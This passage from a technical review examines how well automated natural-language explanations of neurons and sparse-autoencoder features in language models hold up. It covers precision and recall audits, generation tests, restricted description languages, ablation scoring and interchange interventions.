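A few of the missed activations were related to the explanation. The team read 100 explanations with missed activations and found at least six in which the neuron also fired on the opposite of the stated concept. One neuron, supposedly for the word "below", fired on "above". Another had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". To test it, the team wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about equally to both, so it seems to have more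 to do with the size of a change than with smallness.

GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", leaving out the role of the preceding word "on". The explanation was too narrow, because the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". It was also too broad, because its false positives were days without "on" before them.

### Groups of neurons

Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so each might be only one part of a larger detector. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the neurons whose explanations were most similar to a given one and fitted a linear probe to them. The probe computes

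f(x) = w · x + b

from the neurons' activations x, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. It learns the weights w and the constant b from separate sentences. These are the resulting F1 scores:

| Number of neurons | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
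| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Groups of neurons predict the concept better than single neurons, but in groups of 16, it hardly matters whether the neurons' explanations mention the concept. Most of the improvement comes from giving the probe more activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones.

### Weak points of the audit

The most obvious objection to the audit is that it counted any activation above zero as firing. Very weak activations appeared as 0 in GPT-4's input, so the audit could penalise it for missing activations it had no way to detect. A higher threshold might well improve recall but couldn't improve precision, because the same words would fit the explanation and fewer of them would count as active.

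The zero threshold probably accounts for little of the poor result. The probe on a single neuron tests this more directly, and it only raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.60 even though its threshold could differ for each explanation.

The correlation of −0.1 is easier to over-read. All 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range hides relationships that are clear over a wide one. Suppose that simulation scores and F1 have a correlation of R across all neurons, and that scores in the sample vary u times as much as scores in general. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the expected correlation in the sample is

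uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

With R = 0.5 and u = 0.25, this is only 0.14. The audit therefore can't show whether a neuron that scores 0.8 has a better explanation than one that scores 0.2. It does show that picking the highest scores among those that are already high gains little. With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01.

I would worry more about the word lists.

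For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5 listed "grateful" and "crucial" (twice), but also "forgive". A neuron that doesn't fire on "forgive" loses precision, even though it is doubtful that the word fits the explanation. Every word also counts equally, however rare it is. A neuron that fires on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta" would make few mistakes in ordinary text but could still score badly here. The audit measures how well an explanation holds across its full meaning, which is a stricter test than predicting typical text.

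The sentences are also short and fairly similar to one another, unlike the web pages GPT-2 XL was trained on. Some neurons may need a context that these sentences lack. Even then, the explanation is inadequate because it didn't mention that context.

The exact figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore depend on choices that another team could reasonably make differently. The finding that an explanation can score above 0.8 and still be wrong about many simple cases is well supported, because it relies on clear-cut examples like "herself" and "2003". The audit gives no estimate for the other 99% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, whose explanations scored lower.

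### Which texts the explainer receives

Some of these errors may go back to the explainer's evidence. GPT-4 saw only each neuron's strongest excerpts, and Paulo and colleagues tested what happens when the explainer gets a wider selection. They used more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B and gave the explainer 40 activating texts for each one. The scoring texts covered the feature's whole range of activation, with an equal number of non-activating ones. The median scores were:

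| Texts given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The differences are small, partly because two effects offset each other. Explanations written from the texts that activate the feature most strongly were better at ruling out texts that don't activate it, but they missed more of the weaker activations than explanations written from the whole range. Those written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

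One feature shows the first problem. The explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when given only the texts that activated the feature most strongly. When given texts from the whole range of activations, the explainer also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader explanation is less elegant but much more accurate, with a detection score of 0.93 compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

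For another feature, the wider selection made the explanation worse. The texts that activated the feature most strongly led to an explanation about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on detection. Texts from the whole range of activations led to a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's experience that top texts work better than random ones, because Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only texts that activated the feature.

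The advantage of the wider selection also depends on the texts used for scoring. EleutherAI found the same pattern in GPT-2 and remarked that scores should rise when the explainer's texts resemble the scoring texts. Paulo and colleagues point out that the fault in narrow explanations wouldn't show up if only the strongest activations were used for scoring.

An explanation may not need to cover weak activations, which EleutherAI thinks tend to be less related to what the feature represents. Someone who wants to know what a feature stands for may prefer a narrow explanation that leaves them out, but finding every text on which the feature is active requires a wider one.

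### Generating texts from an explanation

The first half of Huang's audit is a generation test. A model reads the explanation and writes texts that should activate the unit, and the tester counts how many do. This estimates precision directly. It might take thousands of randomly sampled texts to show that "year 2000 and 2001" is too broad an explanation for a neuron that fires only on "2000", but a model asked for examples would probably write one about 2001 straight away.

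EleutherAI ran this test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, with ten texts for each, and a significant fraction of the explanations failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. However, the test covers only the texts the model writes, so it can miss that an explanation is far too broad. For example, if a feature activates on "don't stop" but not on other uses of "stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" still gets a perfect score when the model writes "don't stop" every time.

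Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built the test into the writing of explanations. GPT-5 proposes four explanations from a feature's ten strongest texts and writes a test sentence for each. It then looks at the feature's actual activation and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The team compared the results with explanations in the style of Neuronpedia on 120 features from three models. Averaged over all the layers they tested, the two measures were:

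| | Single-pass explanations | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| How reliably generated texts activate the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| How well the explanation predicts activations on held-out texts | 0.64 | 0.71 |

One feature in the small model Qwen3-4B had the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

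The gain on generated texts is much larger than the gain on held-out ones. Part of this difference is expected, since SAGE improves its explanations with the same sort of test as the one in the first row. The figures for individual layers are also uncertain because each layer had only ten features. Still, explanations that predicted existing text moderately well were often a poor basis for writing new text. Huang's audit found the same weakness in GPT-2 XL.

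### When the feature is at fault

A generated text can also fail because of the feature itself. If a feature fires on some sentences about watermelons but not on others that look just the same, no plain-English explanation will predict its activations well.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the explanation. They gave 15 texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write 10 similar ones, and measured the share of the new texts that also activated the feature. This share, which they call sensitivity, is close to the precision a perfect explanation would have.

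Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled for being too rare or for no longer activating when their texts were shortened.

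Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate it, so poor imitation probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

In an early trial, Tian and colleagues added an automated explanation to the prompt alongside the 15 examples. The new texts then activated the feature less often than texts written from the examples alone, apparently because many explanations were too general.

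### Separating kinds of error

A single score doesn't show whether an explanation is too broad, too narrow or about only one of several meanings. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use separate measures for this. (A fourth one, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.)

Clarity is a generation test. A model writes texts from the explanation, and the score compares their activations with those of random natural texts:

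clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the probability that a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. Clarity is 0.8 if this happens nine times out of ten and 0 if it happens half the time.

For the other two measures, a model rates natural texts by whether they express the concept. Responsiveness applies the same formula to compare texts that clearly express the concept with those that clearly don't. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts with the concept. It uses average precision, but treats the feature as the predictor instead of the explanation, so low purity means the explanation has poor recall.

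The measures can disagree, as they do for a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt". With the explanation "belt", clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are still high, presumably because few of the natural texts, which come from different levels of the feature's activation, mention belts as clothing.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 units each from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and its autoencoders:

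| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| features, autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| features, autoencoder with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Features have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, but it is harder to write a text that activates them. The team found many features whose explanations, such as "belt", were close to the right idea but not precise enough. The larger autoencoder does worse on all three measures, probably because it divides concepts more finely and the explainer fails to describe the finer distinctions.

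In a comparison that Huang's audit couldn't make, Puri and colleagues also looked at Transluce's explanations for neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the tenth that had the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. The top tenth had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness, and its purity was worse. The comparison covers the sample's full range of scores, so a narrow range can't explain this result. Puri and colleagues blame the explainer's training, which rewarded high simulation scores. Polysemantic neurons may also contribute, since an explanation can score well by describing only the meaning shared by the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. The evidence is limited to one layer, and Transluce had already picked each explanation as the best of 25.

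### Near-miss counterexamples

The most informative test texts lie close to the boundary that an explanation draws, and it matters which side they are on. Take once more the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't":

| Explanation | Test text | Fits the explanation? | Activates the feature? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | the bus will stop here | yes | no | too broad |
| "stop" after "don't" | the rain won't stop | no | yes | too narrow |

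An explanation is too broad if the neuron or feature stays inactive on texts that only just fit it, and too narrow if the neuron or feature activates on texts that only just fall outside it. SAGE's test with "won't" checked whether an explanation was too broad.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to search for what they call close negative sentences, which they use to refute explanations that are too broad. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test whether features that supposedly represent reasoning respond only to cue words that tend to accompany it. They insert tokens into texts and have a language model guide the search for counterexamples.

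*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on two sets of prompts written by a model: some that should activate the feature, and near misses, which are close in meaning but shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, so an explanation that succeeds on every activating prompt but only half of the near misses scores 67%. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the paper's system scored 82.1% before revising its explanations and 91.4% after, compared with 78.3% for SAGE.

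The lead over SAGE probably somewhat overstates the advantage of Liu's system, which revises its explanations to do well on this score, while SAGE doesn't. The same model also writes the explanations and the test prompts, so both may omit the same possibilities. EleutherAI had noted in 2024 that models had trouble writing texts that almost contain a concept, and the test is easier when those texts aren't close to the concept.

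### The vagueness of ordinary language

All these tests depend on being able to tell whether a text fits an explanation. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for this. One of GPT-4's explanations is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Another refers to words "related to the prefix 'an'", which could mean words that start with those two letters or words with any negative prefix, including "un-" and "in-".

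The same explanation of the same neuron can have very different precision depending on how it is read. Suppose a neuron fires only on periods, and its explanation is again "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the explanation is read as covering only periods, its precision is 1. If it is read as also covering question marks and exclamation marks, and a tester tries all three equally often, its precision is 1/3.

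People cope with vagueness by asking each other what they mean, which a reader of 300,000 finished explanations can't do. The explainer could use a stricter form of English, with fixed meanings for words like "specifically". But Huang and colleagues argue that readers would then have to learn those meanings, and the main attraction of natural language is that it takes no special training. In that case, it might be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

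This is a good argument against treating every measured precision as a fact about the explanation alone. It doesn't explain away the audit's results, because the team removed ambiguous sentences. For example, Thursday counts as a day of the week however the explanation is read. Vague explanations can also be useful, since some features may be about things like sarcasm. A short program can check for a four-digit number, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises sarcasm.

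### A restricted language

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried a compromise. Their language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches a category such as colours. These can follow one another, serve as alternatives or apply only in a given context. The "stop" feature would come out as

`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

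which leaves no doubt about the bus.

Given a brief definition of the language and a few examples, GPT-4o-mini described 100 features per layer from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Its descriptions were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English. Boggust and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than 5% on clarity for all three sets of features, but they could do so for only one set on detection and one on responsiveness.

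Descriptions in the restricted language were more consistent. When the explainer received different samples of the same feature's texts, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time with the restricted language, 12.2% of the time with OpenAI's prompt, and never with EleutherAI's.

To test whether the change makes descriptions harder to understand, Boggust and colleagues gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts. Each participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The difference in activation between the best phrase and the near miss shows how well the participant understood the feature's limits. After a short introduction and one example, participants did as well or better with the restricted language on 9 of the 12 features.

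Extra words in the English descriptions sometimes misled people. One feature activates on "expected to", but its English description also included the claim that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly.

This partly addresses the worry about training, at least for experts, though other readers may find the notation harder. The study's English descriptions also came from the wordiest method, with a median length of 139 characters against 41 for the restricted language. OpenAI's prompt produces English descriptions with a median of 55 characters, but the study didn't test those on people. Some of the benefit may therefore come from brevity rather than the formal syntax.

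Short descriptions could also omit context that participants needed. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences, but its restricted description mentioned only the days. Many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned days "indicating specific events", and participants who saw it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

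The language also leaves some vagueness, because a field is an ordinary phrase inside brackets and the reader has to decide what it covers. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" as well.

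## Testing explanations by intervening on the model

An explanation can predict a unit's activations perfectly without showing what effect the unit has. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, while a separate vector determines what it adds to the layer's output. Setting that vector to zero would leave the neuron's activations and its explanation's simulation score unchanged, but the neuron would no longer affect anything. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses. OpenAI's neuron for periods is a less extreme example, since knowing that it fires on periods doesn't establish whether it prompts a capital letter or helps count sentences.

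To find out what a unit does, a researcher has to change its activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. Some interventions replace the unit's activations with a simulator's predictions to see whether the model still behaves normally. Others amplify the unit's activation or replace it with a value from a different text to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

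### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues proposed an intervention test, ablation scoring, alongside the correlation. The subject model runs on a text as usual, except that the simulator's predictions replace one neuron's real activations. The score compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))].

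| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m(x) | the model's next-token probabilities at each token of text x |
| n = s(x) | neuron n takes its simulated activations |
| n = μ | neuron n takes its mean activation at every token |
| AvgJSD | Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens |
| E | average over texts |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities P and Q are, by comparing each with their average M:

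JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

Suppose the model normally gives two next tokens a probability of 0.5 each. With the simulated activation the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and with the mean activation they become 0.7 and 0.3. The divergences from the normal output are 0.0051 and 0.0210, so the ablation score is 1 − 0.0051/0.0210 ≈ 0.76. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 means that they change it as much as the mean does, and a negative score means that they change it more.

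In this example, the mean shifts the probabilities twice as far as the simulated activation does, but the divergence is about four times as large. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. If the model is about equally sensitive at every token, and the best straight-line formula has put the predictions on the neuron's scale, then

ablation score ≈ 1 − E[(s − a)²] / E[(μ − a)²] = r²,

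where a is the true activation and r is the simulation score. GPT-2 XL's average correlation of 0.16 would thus correspond to an ablation score below 0.03.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy and mostly used it instead, because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. One run of the subject model gives the true activations of every neuron, but ablation scoring needs separate runs for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht also describe the test as "proposed but not used". This is slightly overstated, because in their contribution notes Bills and colleagues credit two team members with carrying out the experiments.

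An intervention would be most informative in the cases where correlation is an especially unreliable proxy. For example, a neuron might fire on hundreds of tokens but change the output on only a few of them. An explanation that is right about most of these tokens but wrong about those few would have a high correlation and a low ablation score.

### How much of the effect lies in the top activations

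Explainers usually work from a unit's strongest activations, so it matters how much of the unit's effect occurs there. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The impact Iₖ(x) of neuron k on image x is the average of these two changes, each taken as a fraction of the model's total. They then sorted the images by activation and computed

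top impact = Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top images / Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images.

Averaged over the neurons, the results were:

| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 has nearly eight times the effect of an average image, but there are so few of these images that their combined effect is very small. In the network's first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly.

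These shares may be too low for language models. The sums include changes whether they help or harm the model, so thousands of tiny and perhaps haphazard changes at low activations add to the total. A sparse feature is also inactive on nearly every token, and setting it to zero there changes nothing. Its whole effect therefore comes from the tokens where it fires, though not necessarily from those where it fires most strongly.

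One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. An explainer that sees only the top images will mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and predict its activation as

s(x) = w₁ P(snow | x) + w₂ P(dog | x) + …,

where a separate image model estimates the probability that each concept is present. Their explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The average ablation score rose from 0.02 to 0.07, still very close to what the mean activation would achieve.

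They also found a clear quadratic relation between the correlation and the ablation score. Their version of ablation scoring uses the absolute change in loss, which grows with the activation error rather than its square. By the same rough reasoning as before, the score should then be about 1 − √(1 − r²), which is close to r²/2 when r is small. For their average correlation this gives 0.074, and they measured 0.073. The agreement suggests that for these neurons the correlation is a good proxy for the ablation score after all, though it is much higher. They note that OpenAI also found, in language models, that most explanations had ablation scores near zero on random texts.

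### Running a model on simulated activations

If explanations were good enough, a model should be able to run on activations predicted from them for a whole layer at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, exactly 32 of which are active at each token, to imitate the feed-forward part of the sixth layer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters read each feature's explanation and a text, and predicted the feature's activation at the last token on the usual scale from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose inserted the predictions and measured the next-token loss. Testing 10,000 texts required about 327 million predictions.

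To put the damage in perspective, they compared the loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training:

| What replaces the layer | Loss similar to that of a model trained on |
|---|---|
| transcoder with its true activations | 25% of the data |
| transcoder with simulated activations, calibrated | 10–15% of the data |
| zeros | about the same |
| transcoder with simulated activations, uncalibrated | almost no data |

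The explanations thus gave the model little or nothing more than it would have had with the layer switched off. When Paulo and Belrose simulated only a random subset of the features, the model did worse than with those features set to zero, and when they chose the features with the best detection scores, it did only slightly better. A sparse autoencoder in the same layer gave similar results.

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame false positives. The specificity of an explanation is the share of silent features that the simulator correctly predicts to be silent, and it averaged about 80%. With 32,736 silent features at each token, the number of false activations is:

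| Specificity | False activations per token | Real activations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 | 32 |
| 99% | about 330 | 32 |
| 99.9% | about 33 | 32 |

Even at 99.9% specificity, half of the predicted activations would be false. A short explanation that sounds right can easily be less specific than this. Explanations with higher detection scores did have better specificity and missed fewer activations.

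The calibration is meant to remove the excess. It sorts a feature's predictions by size and gives each one the true activation of the same rank, so if the feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This removes most of the false activations but also many correct ones. The calibration is also hard to do accurately, because a typical feature fires on about one token in 1,000, so the 10,000 contexts used contain only about ten of its activations. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the actual distribution instead of this estimate, the model did do better than with zeros.

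The choice of calibration may also make the explanations look worse than they are. It gives the predictions the same mean and variance as the true activations, so their average squared error is 2(1 − r) times that variance, where r is the correlation between the two. For a rare feature, predicting zero everywhere gives an error about equal to the variance, so the predictions have a lower error only if r is above 0.5. Squared error isn't the same as the model's loss, but an explanation with a correlation of 0.3 contains some information and could still fail this test. Shrinking weak predictions towards zero, as OpenAI did in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, would avoid the problem.

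The experiment also doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from that of the simulator. An 8-billion-parameter model is a fairly weak simulator, and a better one would probably make fewer false predictions from the same sentences. But it would have to reduce them by a factor of about two hundred to bring 6,500 down to the number of real activations, which seems unlikely from a better simulator alone. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, later described the outcome as "mostly negative results".

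### Interchange interventions

Inserting simulated activations tests whether an explanation preserves the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that a neuron explained as "years" carries the year from one part of the model's computation to the next.

GPT-2 XL can continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. An interchange intervention combines the two:

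1. Run the model on the sentence about 2000 (the source) and record the neuron's activation at a chosen token.
2. Run the model on the sentence about 2023 (the base), but give the neuron the recorded activation at that token.
3. Look at the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now say 2001. If it still says 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

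Write b for the base, s for the source and z for the recorded activation. If M(s) is the state of the model when it runs on s, and τ reads the answer off that state, the explanation passes when

τ(M with the neuron set to z, run on b) = τ(M(s)).

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which this holds. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs per task, built from at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, so that a failure couldn't be due to the model's ignorance. They chose six concepts that are common in GPT-4's explanations and gave each two tasks, such as:

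| Concept | Text | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| numbers | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| verbs | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| locations | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| names of people | Alice didn't come because | she |
| time expressions | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
| plurals | We saw the trees, which | were |

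They used two tasks because neurons with the same vague explanation may do different jobs. For example, one neuron explained as "numerical values" might detect a number, while another with the same explanation might compare two numbers. They intervened at the word itself in the first half of the network and at the last token in the second half, since the model has usually moved the relevant information there by then.

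A single neuron might be too small a part of the model to change an answer, so they also intervened on groups. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, took the top K%, and swapped their activations at once. In GPT-2 XL, 1% of a layer is 64 neurons. For comparison, they used random groups of the same size, and groups of neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on the other tokens in the test sentences.

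The groups of neurons chosen by their activations were far better than the others at changing GPT-2 XL's answer. The groups chosen using GPT-4's explanations beat random groups only on numbers, where they were still much less effective than the groups chosen by activations. On other topics, such as capital cities, they did about as well as random groups.

### Bad explanations or the wrong units

These results count against the explanations, because better groups of neurons were available. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect, but GPT-4's explanations failed to identify them. This isn't surprising, since even the highest-scoring explanations did poorly on new sentences.

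However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the explanations. Huang and colleagues used the words in the test sentences to choose the activation-based groups, while GPT-4 wrote each one-sentence explanation from five excerpts. Suppose a neuron responds to locations, dates and the word "however", and its strongest activations are on dates. It may well help the model find a capital city, and its activations would show this, but a correct explanation of its top excerpts would mention only dates. Ranking neurons by explanation would miss it even if GPT-4 had described the excerpts correctly.

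Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron reliably changed the answer, so no explanation of a single neuron could have passed the test, however accurate. They take their results as evidence that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects. However, the accuracy measure counts only complete changes of answer, so it misses small effects. If a neuron supplies a thousandth of the signal for "Canada", swapping it will make Ottawa very slightly less likely without changing the answer. That 20% of a layer is still 1,280 neurons, and in the middle and later layers Huang and colleagues had to intervene on several layers together to have any effect.

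Later work is slightly more favorable to neurons. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement by intervening on only about a hundred of them, so a small group of neurons can have a clear function even if none of them could perform it alone.

The test also goes beyond what OpenAI claimed, since Bills and colleagues offered the explanations only as descriptions of the text that activates a neuron. An explanation can describe that text correctly and still fail every interchange intervention. But the experiment does rule out, at least for these concepts, using GPT-4's explanations to find where GPT-2 XL stores the information it needs for a task.

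### Features with simpler outputs than inputs

Some units are hard to explain by the text that activates them because their role is to prepare a particular output. Paulo and colleagues describe an "output feature" in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires in contexts where such a word is likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description, and the feature's explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

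Accurately describing the contexts in which a feature fires is harder than describing its effect, because the explainer would have to work out roughly what the model computed before the feature fired. For the effect, it only has to notice what the promoted words have in common. This difference should matter more as models become more capable, because the earlier computation may get harder to follow while the feature's effect stays simple.

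Paulo and colleagues therefore gave the explainer a few prompts with the tokens whose probability rose most when they amplified the feature. They tested the resulting explanations with intervention scoring. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second model, the scorer, reads each continuation followed by a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and assigns a probability to the explanation as the missing words. The score is

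S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)],

where z is the explanation, i is a continuation with the feature amplified and g is a normal one. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.001 after the normal text, S = ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, and adjust the intervention for each feature so that the strengths match.

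Explanations of real features scored higher than both shuffled explanations and explanations of features from a random autoencoder, especially for strong interventions. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features' intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with their fuzzing scores, so features with poor fuzzing scores were, on average, a little easier to explain by their effects.

This is only modest evidence for the idea of output features. Early layers had low intervention scores throughout and showed little relation between the two scores. Layer 41 also showed little relation, for reasons that Paulo and colleagues say are less clear. The negative relation elsewhere does show that a low fuzzing score isn't a good reason to dismiss a feature as uninterpretable. But it doesn't show that a good explanation of when a feature fires is a bad guide to what the feature does, because the two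 scores belong to different explanations, one written from activating texts and the other from output changes.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to write explanations from a feature's output. One looks up which tokens in the vocabulary the feature's output vector promotes. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. Neither requires searching a large body of text for activating examples, so explaining only a few features takes much less computation.

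They tested the output-based explanations and the usual input-based ones, which are written from the texts that activate a feature most, on how well they described when the feature fires and what it does when amplified. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-based explanations were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. Sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

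### Testing inputs and outputs together

A combined explanation can blur which part describes the input and which the output. Liu and colleagues keep them apart. Their 2026 system writes one explanation of what activates a feature, another of what the feature promotes, and a third of how the two are connected. Besides the test with activating prompts and near misses, it scores the output explanation by

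output score = coverage − penalty.

Coverage is the share of the total increase in token scores that falls on tokens fitting the explanation. The penalty is the sum of the decreases in the scores of tokens fitting the explanation, divided by the total increase. Suppose that amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "garden" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The explanation "affectionate words" scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83. "Words describing animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores 5/6 − 1.5/6 ≈ 0.58.

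The system averaged 67% on this score over 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, while the amplification method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged 28%. This gap is better evidence of the value of revision than of a difference between the two ways of looking at outputs, because Liu's system revises its explanations to raise the score and uses over 150 times as many tokens, while the amplification method makes one attempt.

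Liu and colleagues then compared inputs with outputs for the 215 features, out of 250, whose explanations passed both tests:

| Relation | Share of features | Example: what activates the feature → what it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| same concept | 29.3% | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| different but related concepts | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

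So for 70.7% of these features, the input explanation alone isn't enough to tell what the feature promotes. The figure depends on how broadly one defines a concept. Liu and colleagues count a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "enacted" as having different input and output concepts, but someone else might reasonably call both legal language. They sorted the features with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves.

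We should also expect the inputs and outputs of some features to differ, because the model is trained to predict the next token. One feature fires on "get it right" and promotes "first", presumably because "the first time" often follows. An explanation of when this feature fires is correct and useful, but readers can't infer the effect from it unless they guess how the sentence continues.

Knowing both sides helps with steering, where someone amplifies a feature to push a model's text towards a concept. Liu and colleagues took 500 concept-feature pairs from a steering benchmark and had a language model judge from the features' explanations which features would work. Across different numbers of retained pairs, the selected pairs scored 23% better than the full set and 31% better than pairs chosen by an earlier filter based on a feature's output effects.

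## Controls: rules that ignore the explanation, and untrained networks

Zero may be the wrong baseline for a simulation score of 0.16, because a predictor can exploit patterns in the scoring texts without an explanation. For example, every set contains a block of strongly activating texts. Untrained networks are another baseline. If explanations of their features score as well as explanations of a trained model's features, a good average score is weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

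### Predicting activity from the order of the texts

Chen made the first comparison on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons sampled from OpenAI's release. The release lists each neuron's five top texts first, so a rule can predict 1 for every token in those texts and 0 for every other token without using the explanation or the words of the texts. An oracle that predicts each text's true average activation scores even higher. Its score, η, is the highest possible score for predictions that are constant within each text.

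| Predictor | What it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | each text's true average activation | 0.288 |
| First-five rule | the order of the texts | 0.227 |
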